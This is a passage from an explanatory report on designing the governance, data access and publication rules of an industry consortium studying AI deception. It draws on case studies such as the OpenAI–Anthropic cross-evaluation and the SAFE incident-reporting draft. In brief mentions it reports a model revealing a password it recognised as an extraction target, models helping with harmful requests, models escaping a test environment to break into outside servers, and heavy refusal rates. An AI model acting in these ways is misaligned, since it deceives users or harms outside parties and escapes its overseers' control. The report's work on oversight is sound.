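These differences occurred together, so we can't tell from two cases which mattered most. But the Council's scientific board did not prevent the abuse, because lawyers could fund projects without going through it. Arden and the others should therefore require every study that uses the consortium's name or money to go through the same committees. The label "special project" does not by itself indicate a problem, since HEI also uses it for work that receives money from additional sponsors. The organiser should ask who chooses and reviews that work.

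The mix of funders probably also matters. If the EPA and a vehicle maker both dislike a result, their reasons are likely to differ, and each has some interest in stopping the other from suppressing it. Arden, Brook and Calder all sell AI models, so their interests are more alike. The Dunmore Trust provides some balance, but only if its income does not come from the laboratories or their owners.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

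Of the four designs, the Frontier Model Forum comes closest to an association. Its page *Our mission* says it relies on its member firms' technical expertise. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, it promised at its launch in 2023 to set up an advisory board to help guide its strategy. However, an adviser cannot make a company release anything. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* reports that members had to show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint initiatives.

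The Frontier Model Forum took about twenty months from its launch to announce its March 2025 information-sharing agreement, partly because the companies had to define the agreement's scope and arrange legal protection. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing as voluntary and limited to member firms, all of which signed the agreement.

Arden's 31 failures might fall outside the agreement. They could count as a vulnerability, but the Forum describes the agreement's scope as narrow and concentrates on risks such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Even if the agreement covered the failures, a company that kept them to itself would not be withholding, because sharing is voluntary and no one has been promised a particular result.

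Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the first progress report, says members shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It plans to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum.

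The report does not give the number of items or name the companies that supplied them. Readers can't tell whether every member contributed or one company supplied most of the items. They also can't tell how long a company waited to share a flaw after finding it, whether anyone refused to share one, or which models became safer as a result. The Forum's claim of success may be correct, but outsiders can't check it.

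The Forum has good reason not to publish jailbreaks that work, but publishing totals would carry much less risk. It could report, to use invented figures, that five of its members had shared 23 items in a quarter, about half of them within nine days of discovery. Real figures of this kind would show whether sharing was common and prompt.

Voluntary, confidential sharing may suit urgent warnings, which need to reach a few security teams quickly. It would work poorly for the deception study, whose main purpose is to produce findings that Arden might prefer to keep quiet.

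### What is known about the planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could have more influence over testing, but it does not appear to have launched. The idea grew from a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

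The companies first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support in the administration. Li (李) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that the planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify independent auditors and define how laboratories should carry out their existing safety promises.

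The companies have not settled whether the body will run tests itself. Li reports that some people in the working group want more testing than the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can currently provide, but they have not agreed how to divide the testing between the two organisations. If the new body ran the tests, it would hold its own records of a failure. A body that only wrote standards might have to rely on a company or an auditor for those records.

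The companies also have not decided who may join. The body would set the thresholds for which models need assessment, so its founders could influence which competitors face extra work. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round. Some in the industry fear that the new standards will make it harder for such developers to compete. Meta's chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

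Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes him asking who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules protect. He has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with the founders, but his questions are fair. At HEI, a regulator and the industry had to agree on the board, while the plan for the new authority gives no public body that power.

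It is also unclear from the available reports who could publish a failed test over a company's objection. Stan notes that the companies have not set out the body's enforcement powers. Well-known outsiders are being considered to lead it, and they could make it more independent, but only if the founders cannot dismiss them for publishing an unwelcome result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July 2026 that such design choices would determine whether such a body works.

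### How voting rules create or remove a veto

Suppose the consortium creates a five-seat board, with one seat each for Arden, Brook, Calder, the Dunmore Trust and an outside scientist. If publication requires unanimity, Arden or any other seat holder can block the paper even when the other four support it. Each added approval also makes honest delays more likely. If each director independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving on time, the chance that all five do so is about 59 per cent, while the chance that at least three do is about 99 per cent.

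If a board has n seats and publication needs k votes, any n − k + 1 directors can block it by withholding their votes. On a five-seat board, one director can block publication if it needs all five votes, two can if it needs four, and three can if it needs three.

A simple majority therefore removes Arden's individual veto, but the three laboratories, Arden, Brook and Calder, still have a joint veto because they hold three of the board's five seats. Brook and Calder may vote with Arden because they fear that the next embarrassing paper will be about their own models.

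To remove the joint veto, the members can give three of the five board seats to independent directors, who have no financial ties to any member. The laboratories jointly choose the fourth director, and the Trust chooses the fifth. If publication needs three votes, these two can block the paper only if at least one independent director joins them. If it needs four, they can block it by themselves.

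Attendance rules can restore the veto. If all five directors must be present for a vote, the laboratories' director can stop the paper by not attending. If one independent director is ill and publication still needs three votes, the other two cannot approve the paper alone. The members can appoint substitutes in advance, or they can agree to publish the paper unless three directors vote to stop it. A two-to-two tie would then no longer prevent publication.

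The members must also decide who appoints the independent directors. HEI's sponsors have to agree on its board, so each can block a candidate. Such a veto is less dangerous than a veto over a paper if members use it before anyone knows the results. But if directors need the members' approval every year, one who voted to publish Arden's failures could lose the seat. Long fixed terms would help, as would letting members dismiss a director only for proven misconduct. If the members could not agree on a replacement within 60 days, the remaining independent directors could choose one from a list that everyone approved at the start.

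Independent directors can vote to publish what the research team has, but they cannot make Arden give the team its newest model. Arden may also contribute less if it expects to lose the vote. One compromise is to let a simple majority decide on publication but require unanimity to increase what a member must contribute. Arden would lose its veto over the paper, but the other members could not vote to demand a model it had never promised.

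## Setting rules for contributing data and model access

Arden owes the other members only the access it has promised, so the wording of the promise matters. If it promises "suitable access to its models", it could provide last year's model in month ten, without the written reasoning, and still keep its promise. A contribution rule leaves less room for this by specifying the item, its format and completeness, the due date, who checks it and what happens if it is late.

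### What a contribution rule must fix

The table compares loose and tight wording for the deception study, with invented figures.

| What the rule fixes | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "A recent model" | The most capable model that Arden's own staff are using on the first day of months 2, 8 and 14 |
| Format and completeness | "Suitable access" | 5,000 questions a day, with the full written reasoning and a list of every filter left on |
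| Date | "As soon as practicable" | The tenth day of each of those months |
| Who checks | Nobody named | An engineer employed by the Dunmore Trust, within ten working days |
| Lateness | "The parties will discuss it" | Arden gives a written reason after 7 days; after 30, the team goes ahead and its paper names the missing model |

Even with the tighter wording, Arden and the team may disagree about which model is the most capable, so the agreement should name a test for ranking the models.

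Members will notice when a model doesn't arrive, but they may not notice that a dataset is missing a tenth of its records. The contributor should therefore state how many records the full dataset contains, what period they cover and which groups of records it has left out.

The engineer can check a model by comparing its performance with what Arden's staff report seeing. If they say it answers 80 per cent of one kind of question correctly, it would usually get between 149 and 171 right in a run of 200. If it gets only 140, the team has good reason to ask whether Arden supplied a different model or changed its settings. The engineer should mix these questions in with the ordinary tests, because otherwise Arden could send the check to its best model and everything else to a weaker one.

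The rule on lateness should cover foreseeable excuses. If Arden may wait until the team passes a security review, the review needs a deadline too, or Arden could delay access to the model by delaying the review. A funder may also be able to stop payments, but the team still needs to know what it can publish without the missing contribution.

### Transfer, hosted access, neutral holders and escrow

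The simplest method is to give the team a copy, so that it can repeat its analysis even if the contributor leaves. This suits Brook's four sets of test situations but not Arden's model, because anyone who obtained the model's weights (the numbers set in training that make it work) could run it without Arden's permission.

Arden can instead keep the model on its own machines and let the team send it questions. This protects the weights, but Arden's staff could see the 31 failures as they happened, and could alter the model or cut off access before the team finished. The agreement can allow only a small support group at Arden to read the team's questions, and can require Arden to record every change it makes to the model.

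A neutral data holder, such as a university archive, can keep a copy of the contributed data and let approved researchers use it. The contributor can then no longer cut off access, and researchers outside the study can check the study later. But the holder can share only what it receives, and it may add delays if it takes months to approve each researcher.

Escrow also uses a neutral holder, but the holder releases the deposit only when agreed conditions are met. Calder could deposit its detection software and the scores, for release if it left the study. The holder should be able to check the condition without judging anyone's behaviour. A condition such as "the team has not received the scores by 1 June" would work, but one such as "Calder has acted unreasonably" could lead to a lawsuit. Someone should also test the deposit by installing the software on an empty machine, to confirm that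 others can run it.

The members may worry that the holder will lose the material, release it too early or refuse to release it. They can encrypt the deposit and divide the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. A straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right has heights of 10, 13 and 16 after one, two and three steps. Calder, the Trust and a law firm each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. The Trust and the law firm could then open the deposit together without Calder's help.

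The deception study could combine these methods. Arden would host its model, Brook would hand over its test situations, and Calder would put its software in escrow. A neutral holder would receive a copy of every answer the models gave.

### Social Science One and the missing Facebook data

Social Science One shows what can happen when researchers secure the right to publish before they secure the data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced the project in April 2018, soon after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, they proposed that a small group of trusted academics would sign confidentiality agreements and learn what data Facebook held. Other researchers would then apply to use the data and could publish without the company's approval.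 Charitable foundations would fund the work so that the researchers did not depend on Facebook's money.

In July 2018 the project invited proposals to study a large dataset about web links shared on Facebook. The dataset was meant to show how many people had seen, clicked and shared each link, with figures for groups of users rather than named individuals. When the first twelve teams won grants in April 2019, Facebook had still not supplied the full dataset. In August the funders said they would begin to wind down their support if Facebook did not deliver it by 30 September. By that deadline researchers had some narrower data and tools, but not the dataset they had applied to use.

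Facebook released the dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. King and Persily wrote that they had expected the work to take about two months but it had taken twenty.

Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect users, following an approach called differential privacy. In its standard form, the approach compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A method M for releasing figures is private to degree ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

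P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Under differential privacy, when ε is small, the published figures would look almost the same with or without any one person's data, so they reveal little about that person. Facebook used a related version that protected users' actions.

The noise makes the data less useful for research. If it typically moves a click count by 40, a link with 10,000 clicks is hardly affected, but a link with 20 clicks may appear to have 60, or a negative number. Georgina Evans and King later showed that ordinary statistical methods can give biased answers on such data, and they developed corrections. These corrections require an accurate description of how the company altered the figures, so a contribution rule should also require the company to provide one.

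In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook then told researchers that it had left out about half of its American users, those who had not engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate their political leaning. The New York Times reported the mistake in September, about nineteen months after the dataset's release.

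Such an omission can badly distort a study of political news. Suppose 30 of 100 politically active users and 10 of 100 inactive users see a false story. The true rate is 20 per cent, but a dataset of only the active users gives 30 per cent. Statistical corrections for the added noise cannot fix this error, because they assume the underlying counts include everyone. Facebook could have exposed the error much earlier by stating how many American users the figures should cover and letting someone else compare the totals.

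Part of the delay before 2020 had a legal or privacy reason. The data covered people's reading habits and politics, the European Union's data protection law had applied since May 2018, and American regulators were investigating Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Developing the noise to protect privacy also took time. But these reasons don't explain why the project invited proposals before anyone had settled whether or how Facebook could release the data. Some of the project's own European advisers complained publicly in December 2019 about the lack of access. The omission that Giglietto uncovered had no legal or privacy reason. Facebook called it a technical error, and the public evidence doesn't show that anyone intended it.

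A laboratory could give similar reasons for delaying sharing its models' written reasoning, which may contain customers' personal details. Before inviting researchers or setting a start date, the members should ask the laboratory's lawyers to approve a small sample. If the lawyers refuse, the members will have lost a few weeks rather than twenty months.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

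Facebook, now Meta, tried a closer form of collaboration for the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both worked with Social Science One, led a group of seventeen outside academics. The group designed the studies and wrote the papers with the company's researchers.

The academics were the lead authors and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could object on legal or privacy grounds, but it could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. The teams registered their plans before analysing the data, so readers could compare the plans with what the teams reported. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics.

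Meta's staff kept control of the raw data. The academics could decide what a paper said about an analysis, but they depended on company employees to prepare the records and tell them what data existed. Versions without names later went to an archive at the University of Michigan, where other researchers can apply to use them. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, almost 33 months after the election.

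Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur and published his assessment, *Independence by permission*, in Science in 2023. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy and the academics independent, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and universities, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta permitted. Outsiders who cannot explore a company's data may never learn which questions they could use it to answer. Arden's researchers would have a similar advantage if they alone knew which records of the model's training existed.

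A later dispute concerned one of the four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm-ranked feed. Over three months, people with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

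During those three months, Facebook also made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims about the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes had reduced misinformation in the comparison group by roughly a quarter. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation better than it does. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in 100 posts are false in the newest-first feed, 4 in the normal feed and 3 in the emergency version. A study during the emergency would find a gap of 2, although the usual gap is 1.

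Guess and colleagues replied that they had studied the algorithm as it ran at the time and had warned in their paper that another version might give different results. This reasonably defends what they measured. But the criticism still matters to anyone who wants to know how the feed behaves in an ordinary month, whether or not Meta acted in bad faith.

The same thing could easily happen in the deception study. If Arden improves its model in the ninth month, the team may compare Brook's old model with Arden's repaired one and report the difference as lasting. Arden should either keep a fixed version available until the tests end or give the team a dated list of changes. A fixed version makes comparisons easier, while readers can use the list to judge whether the findings still apply to the product on sale.

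### Automatic release under the Bermuda Principles

Geneticists found a way to avoid many of these arguments. In February 1996, leaders of the publicly funded effort to read the human genome met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories would automatically put assembled stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters online, preferably within 24 hours. The laboratories would submit finished sequence to public databases immediately. Major funders, including Britain's Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health, supported the rule.

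The 24-hour rule gave laboratories almost no opportunity to withhold data. A laboratory has to know a finding is valuable before it can decide to hold it back for that reason, and a day was rarely enough to discover what a new stretch of DNA did. The rule also did not require a committee or a lawyer to approve the release. Because data arrived steadily, other laboratories could notice if one of them stopped sending any.

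A laboratory is more tempted to withhold data once it knows which data are valuable. Suppose that one stretch of data in 1,000 could earn a laboratory 500 units if kept secret, and that the rest would earn nothing. Before the laboratory knows which stretch is valuable, sharing one means giving up 0.5 units on average. Once it knows, sharing the valuable one means giving up 500. Members will therefore accept a sharing rule in advance that they would be tempted to break later.

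*The Bermuda Triangle* (Kathryn Maxson Jones, Rachel Ankeny and Robert Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how the Bermuda principles grew out of habits of sharing among scientists who studied a small worm, and how they met resistance in some countries. The principles did not stop a laboratory from working slowly on a region that interested its scientists. Scientists also feared that someone else would use their data to publish first. So at a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and researchers agreed that people who used early data should respect the producers' interest in publishing the first full analysis.

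DNA sequence was unusually easy to release because it came in a standard format and the public databases already existed. An AI model's answers may contain personal details or instructions for causing harm, so a consortium can't post all of them online every night.

It can, however, send them automatically to a neutral holder. In the deception study, the software that puts Brook's questions to Arden's model could save each answer to the holder's archive before anyone scored it. Arden would have no chance to approve the answers first, and nobody would yet know how many failures they contained. Arden could still shut down its model halfway through, but the archive would show that the answers stopped at, say, question 212 of 400.

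Automatic deposit settles only who has the data. The members still have to agree on when a paper may be published and how long anyone may take to object, but Arden could no longer win that argument by keeping the only copy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025. This is the best-documented exchange between leading AI laboratories, but it involved much less access than the deception study would need. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025).

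Both companies used a public API, the service through which paying developers send questions to a model from their own software. Many outside researchers could have obtained that access without a special agreement. The companies also relaxed some of the safety filters around the models, which would otherwise have interrupted the tests. Because each company ran its own tests, neither had to give the other a copy beforehand.

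The limits on access affected what each company could learn. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, while OpenAI could print passages of Opus 4's reasoning in its report, including one in which the model recognised an attempt to extract a password and then revealed the password anyway. The team in the deception study needs this kind of reasoning to tell a mistake from a deception. Companies make different things available through their APIs, so an agreement that promises both sides "API access" can give them quite different evidence.

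Incompatible software also limited the testing. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing software worked poorly with the API the model required. OpenAI found the exercise straightforward overall but thought more standard testing software would make it easier to repeat. A trial connection a month before the start would reveal such a problem in time to fix it.

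Neither company treated the results as an exact ranking. Each knew its own models better, and some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat particular models. A conversation that tricks one model may not expose another's weaknesses. If Brook wrote its test situations while experimenting on its own model, the team would have the same problem, so Brook should say how it developed those situations.

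The testers saw the findings first. The companies then exchanged results before publishing, which Bowman and colleagues say was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Seeing criticism of its own models before the public does lets a company correct errors, but it also lets the company ask for gentler wording.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published unfavourable findings about the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests in simulated tests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in its tests for false statements, and that they resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic also reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models. These findings suggest that rivals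 who test each other's models will publish some criticism, though outsiders cannot tell whether either company left anything out.

Both reports appeared on 27 August 2025, about seven weeks after the tests ended. Publishing simultaneously may have helped, since each company held findings about the other and neither had to publish first. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, so the reports described models that had powered ChatGPT until shortly before publication.

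Reports disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic are still negotiating a possible second round of cross-testing. On 22 September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described talks on a legally binding agreement as still in progress. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary, so his account is weak evidence by itself. However, The Information's original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, looks for a solution in "the recent past", which fits an abandoned deal better than one still under negotiation. Neither company appears to have published results from a second exchange.

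The reported terms would again have covered commercially available models through an API. Rai adds that neither company would have retained the other's test data. That condition makes sense because a tester could otherwise train a cheaper imitation of a rival's model on that model's answers, a practice called distillation. But if both companies deleted the answers, nobody could later check a disputed finding. They could meet both needs by leaving the answers with a neutral holder that lets reviewers read them but forbids training on them.

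Ehsan also says legal liability is an obstacle. If Brook warns Arden in writing about a dangerous flaw and Arden sells the model anyway, an injured customer could use the warning in court. Arden's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody test the model. A rule that applied to every laboratory would at least remove the advantage of staying out.

### Deadlines in the draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

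In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would set deadlines for reporting incidents. The draft followed July reports by OpenAI that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and by Anthropic that its models had attacked real targets during tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

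The Linux Foundation's official announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes a confidential system for collecting reports of security incidents and near misses, warning affected organisations and turning repeated failures into practical advice. It compares this to the system American aviation workers use to report safety problems to NASA in confidence. The announcement calls for "timely notification" but does not specify a number of days. The figures below come from accounts of the draft in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive.

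| What a member would do | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first report in confidence | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, with exceptions |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

The draft defines in some detail what members must report. Axios reports that they would have to disclose cases in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. They would also have to preserve evidence, such as the instructions the system received and the tools it used. A company would have to report an incident even if it thought its model was attacking a simulation. Without this rule,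 companies could use that belief as a reason not to report incidents like those in July, when the models were supposed to be taking tests.

The 30-day deadline is looser because it has an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Almost any serious incident involves at least one of these. If the company that had the incident also decides whether the exception applies, it can postpone the public report for as long as its lawyers have concerns. A stronger rule would require someone else to approve each extension for a fixed number of days, and require a public notice when a report is overdue.

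Members would also take a legal risk by reporting. According to Axios, the draft gives them no formal protection if they disclose damaging details. The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway because computer security specialists are used to sharing information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but his company helped write the proposal.

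SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance has many members, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that they did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which are among the companies that build the most capable models. Hundreds of other organisations were waiting for approval to join. Asked whether members would share information with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some would always wonder whether sharing was best for their own company.

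SAFE's deadlines, if members adopt them, would cover only part of what a research consortium needs. They start after an incident, but Arden could delay the deception study without causing one. Arden's 31 false answers in a controlled test would probably not count as an incident, since no outside system was entered and no confidential information escaped. The members would still need to set their own deadlines for supplying the model and depositing the answers.

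## Writing the publication clause

Even if a neutral holder has every answer Arden's model gave, the research team still needs the right to publish what those answers show. The publication clause of the consortium agreement sets the conditions for publishing. Suppose the team has finished its paper on the deception study and is ready to show it to Arden, Brook, Calder and the Dunmore Trust.

### What the clause has to settle

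The team first gives the members notice that it plans to publish. The clause should specify what the team sends as well as when. If the team sends only a summary, Arden can reply that it cannot judge the paper yet and that its time to respond has not begun. Sending the full draft avoids that argument.

The members then have an objection window, a fixed period in which they may object to the planned publication. It should start on the day the team sends the draft, because anyone can check that date, rather than the day Arden's lawyers read it.

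The clause should also list the permitted grounds for objecting. If it refers only to a member's "legitimate interests", Arden can argue that it has a legitimate interest in its sales. A narrower clause might allow a member to object only if publication would reveal confidential information, an invention it has not yet patented, or a weakness it is still fixing. Dangerous findings can also justify a delay, but they need a separate procedure.

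A member that objects to a paper should have to propose an edit. If Arden writes only that the paper is "misleading", the team could revise it for months without learning what would satisfy the company. With replacement wording from Arden, the team can accept the change or show an independent reviewer that it would delete the 31 failures from the paper.

Finally, the clause needs a maximum delay and a rule for what silence means. Arden can stop the paper by not answering an email if silence counts as refusal, but has to object openly and give a reason if it counts as consent. An agreement that defaults to publication goes further, because the team releases the results when the deadline passes unless a member has proved one of the listed grounds for delay.

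### Rights to comment, delay and refuse

A right to comment lets a member read the draft and point out mistakes, but the team decides what to change. A right to delay lets the member hold the paper back for a limited time, and a right to refuse, or veto, lets it block publication permanently.

A contract may give a member a veto without calling it one, through a right to delay publication with no end date or a right to delete anything the member dislikes. Deletion can be worse for readers than delay, because a paper without Brook's fourth set of test situations would still look complete.

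An older survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that such rights were common at research centres that American universities ran with industry. Of the signed agreements, 35 per cent let the sponsor delete information, 53 per cent let it delay publication, and 30 per cent allowed both, so 58 per cent included at least one of these rights.

Every member of the deception study should be able to comment on the paper, since even a hostile reader may find a real error. The laboratories can also reasonably ask for a short delay, because they may have a weakness to fix. A veto is harder to justify when the team can cut a trade secret and publish the rest. If Arden refuses to join without a veto, the others can offer it one over named secrets, such as its model's internal design, but not over the rate at which the model deceives people.

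### How a consent clause blocked the Synthroid study

In May 1988 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint Laboratories, the drug company funding her study. Flint made Synthroid, the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little, and paid Dong to compare it with three competing products. Both sides expected Synthroid to do best, and Dong had earlier published a letter that favoured it over most of its rivals.

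Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial by a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, describes what followed. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found that all four products were bioequivalent, meaning that patients absorbed about the same amount of the hormone at about the same rate. The team calculated that switching patients from Synthroid to the other products might save $356 million a year. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study.

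Boots objected to the choice of patients, the checks on whether they took their tablets, the reliability of the laboratory tests, the measure of bioequivalence and the statistics. It complained that the team had left out procedures that the study plan had never required. It also alleged ethical problems, but did not respond when the university asked for specific allegations it could investigate. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Company representatives had visited about three times a year during the study, and Boots had agreed in advance to the statistical methods it now criticised.

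Some of the scientific disagreement was real. Company researchers wanted to adjust the results for patients' baseline hormone levels, and after this adjustment the products no longer looked equivalent. Dong's team thought the adjustment inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. Rennie conceded that the products gave similar averages on an important long-term measure but that individual patients' values differed, which might matter to someone changing products. Doctors could have weighed these points if both sides had published them. But the company could stop the paper by withholding consent, without having to win the argument.

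Dong sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. After five experts reviewed it, the journal accepted it in November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before that date. A university lawyer had once told her the clause was unlikely to cause a problem, but another now warned her the university would not defend her team if Boots sued. Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the paper could have hurt the sale. The chemical company BASF bought the business in March for $1.4 billion.

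The university already had a rule against such contracts. The rule allowed a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 days if someone needed to file for a patent. But the university had no general requirement for a central office to check the contracts until 1993. The organiser of a consortium should therefore ask each member's legal office to confirm in writing that the publication clause complies with the member's own rules.

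The clause restricted the researchers but not the company. In July 1995 three company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. One of the three was an associate editor of the journal. If only one side needs permission to publish, the other can present the results first and in its own way.

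Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now sold Synthroid, agreed not to block the paper after the Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996 and American drug regulators criticised its marketing that November. It still maintained that the data did not support the conclusions. JAMA published the paper unchanged on 16 April 1997, more than six years after the study ended, with the company's letters and the researchers' replies in the same issue. Synthroid users sued over inflated prices. According to The Nation, the company offered close to $100 million to settle, long after the sale to BASF had gone through.

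Rennie was a JAMA editor and hardly neutral, and the company denied threatening Dong with a lawsuit over lost sales. Rennie also considered the length of the delay extreme. But the contract was weak regardless of anyone's motives, because it set no deadline and required no reason for refusing publication.

### Current European and American terms

Many research projects funded by the European Union base their member agreements on a template, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024). Under the template, a member must give the others 45 days' notice before publishing its own results, and they have 30 days from receiving the notice to object in writing. If nobody objects in time, the member may publish. The procedure applies during the project and for one year afterwards, although members can change that period. They can also set different periods for papers and short abstracts,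 which would help a team with a conference deadline.

The template allows an objection if publication would harm the protection of a party's results or background, significantly harm its legitimate interests in them, or reveal its confidential information. The objector must make a precise request for changes. It may ask for a delay of up to 90 days from the date of its objection.

DESCA offers much better protection than Dong's contract, but Arden could still use it to obstruct the deception study. DESCA lets a member object to protect its legitimate interests, and does not expressly exclude lost sales from them. Even after the 90-day limit, the team may publish only if it has addressed the objection. If Arden says it has not, the paper may have no firm release date.

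A separate paragraph bars anyone from including another party's unpublished results or background in a publication without its written approval, which could give a member a veto. According to the template's notes, each party should decide when its own material first appears, which is reasonable for an invention. In the deception study, however, Calder produces the scores and might own them, so it could refuse to let the team print them. The members can avoid this by approving, when they sign the agreement, the use of all results in the team's papers.

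These terms come from version 2.0. Version 2.1 was released in March 2026, and BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), a notice from a Bavarian research funding office, does not list the publication periods among the main changes. Members should still check the text of version 2.1 before copying a number from version 2.0.

Horizon Europe's grant agreement, the contract that funds a project, sets shorter default periods. Polytechnic Institute of Viseu's *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility (Article 17)* (2022) gives them as 15 days' notice and 15 days to object. An objector must show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. Members may agree on other periods, as those using the template do. A project starting now should confirm the figures in the newer edition, the European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Horizon Europe Programme*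 (2026), dated 1 June.

The shorter periods suit AI research better, but they leave little time to settle a dispute. A member could object on the fifteenth day, just as the paper is due to appear. The template's longer periods leave the team about two weeks between the last day for objections and the planned publication.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NIST AI Consortium, whose members sign a cooperative research and development agreement. In May 2026 NIST broadened the consortium's work, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and told existing members to sign an amendment. NIST gives the agreement template to qualifying applicants, who should check how it treats research papers before committing staff or data.

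The amendment tightly controls what members say about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe it publicly only in a set text, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse products. They may also repost NIST's announcements. A member that wants to publish an outside piece, such as an opinion article, must send the draft to NIST for clearance. The FAQs give no deadline for that review and list no grounds for refusal.

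Controls on publicity can stop a company from using a government agency's name to sell its products, and they need not apply to scientific papers. But they might make a member wait for NIST's approval before explaining in a newspaper why it disagreed with a finding. Separate agreements may also cover results about the newest models. NIST (2026) lists memoranda with leading laboratories that provide for confidential sharing of test results.

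### How three objections can take a year

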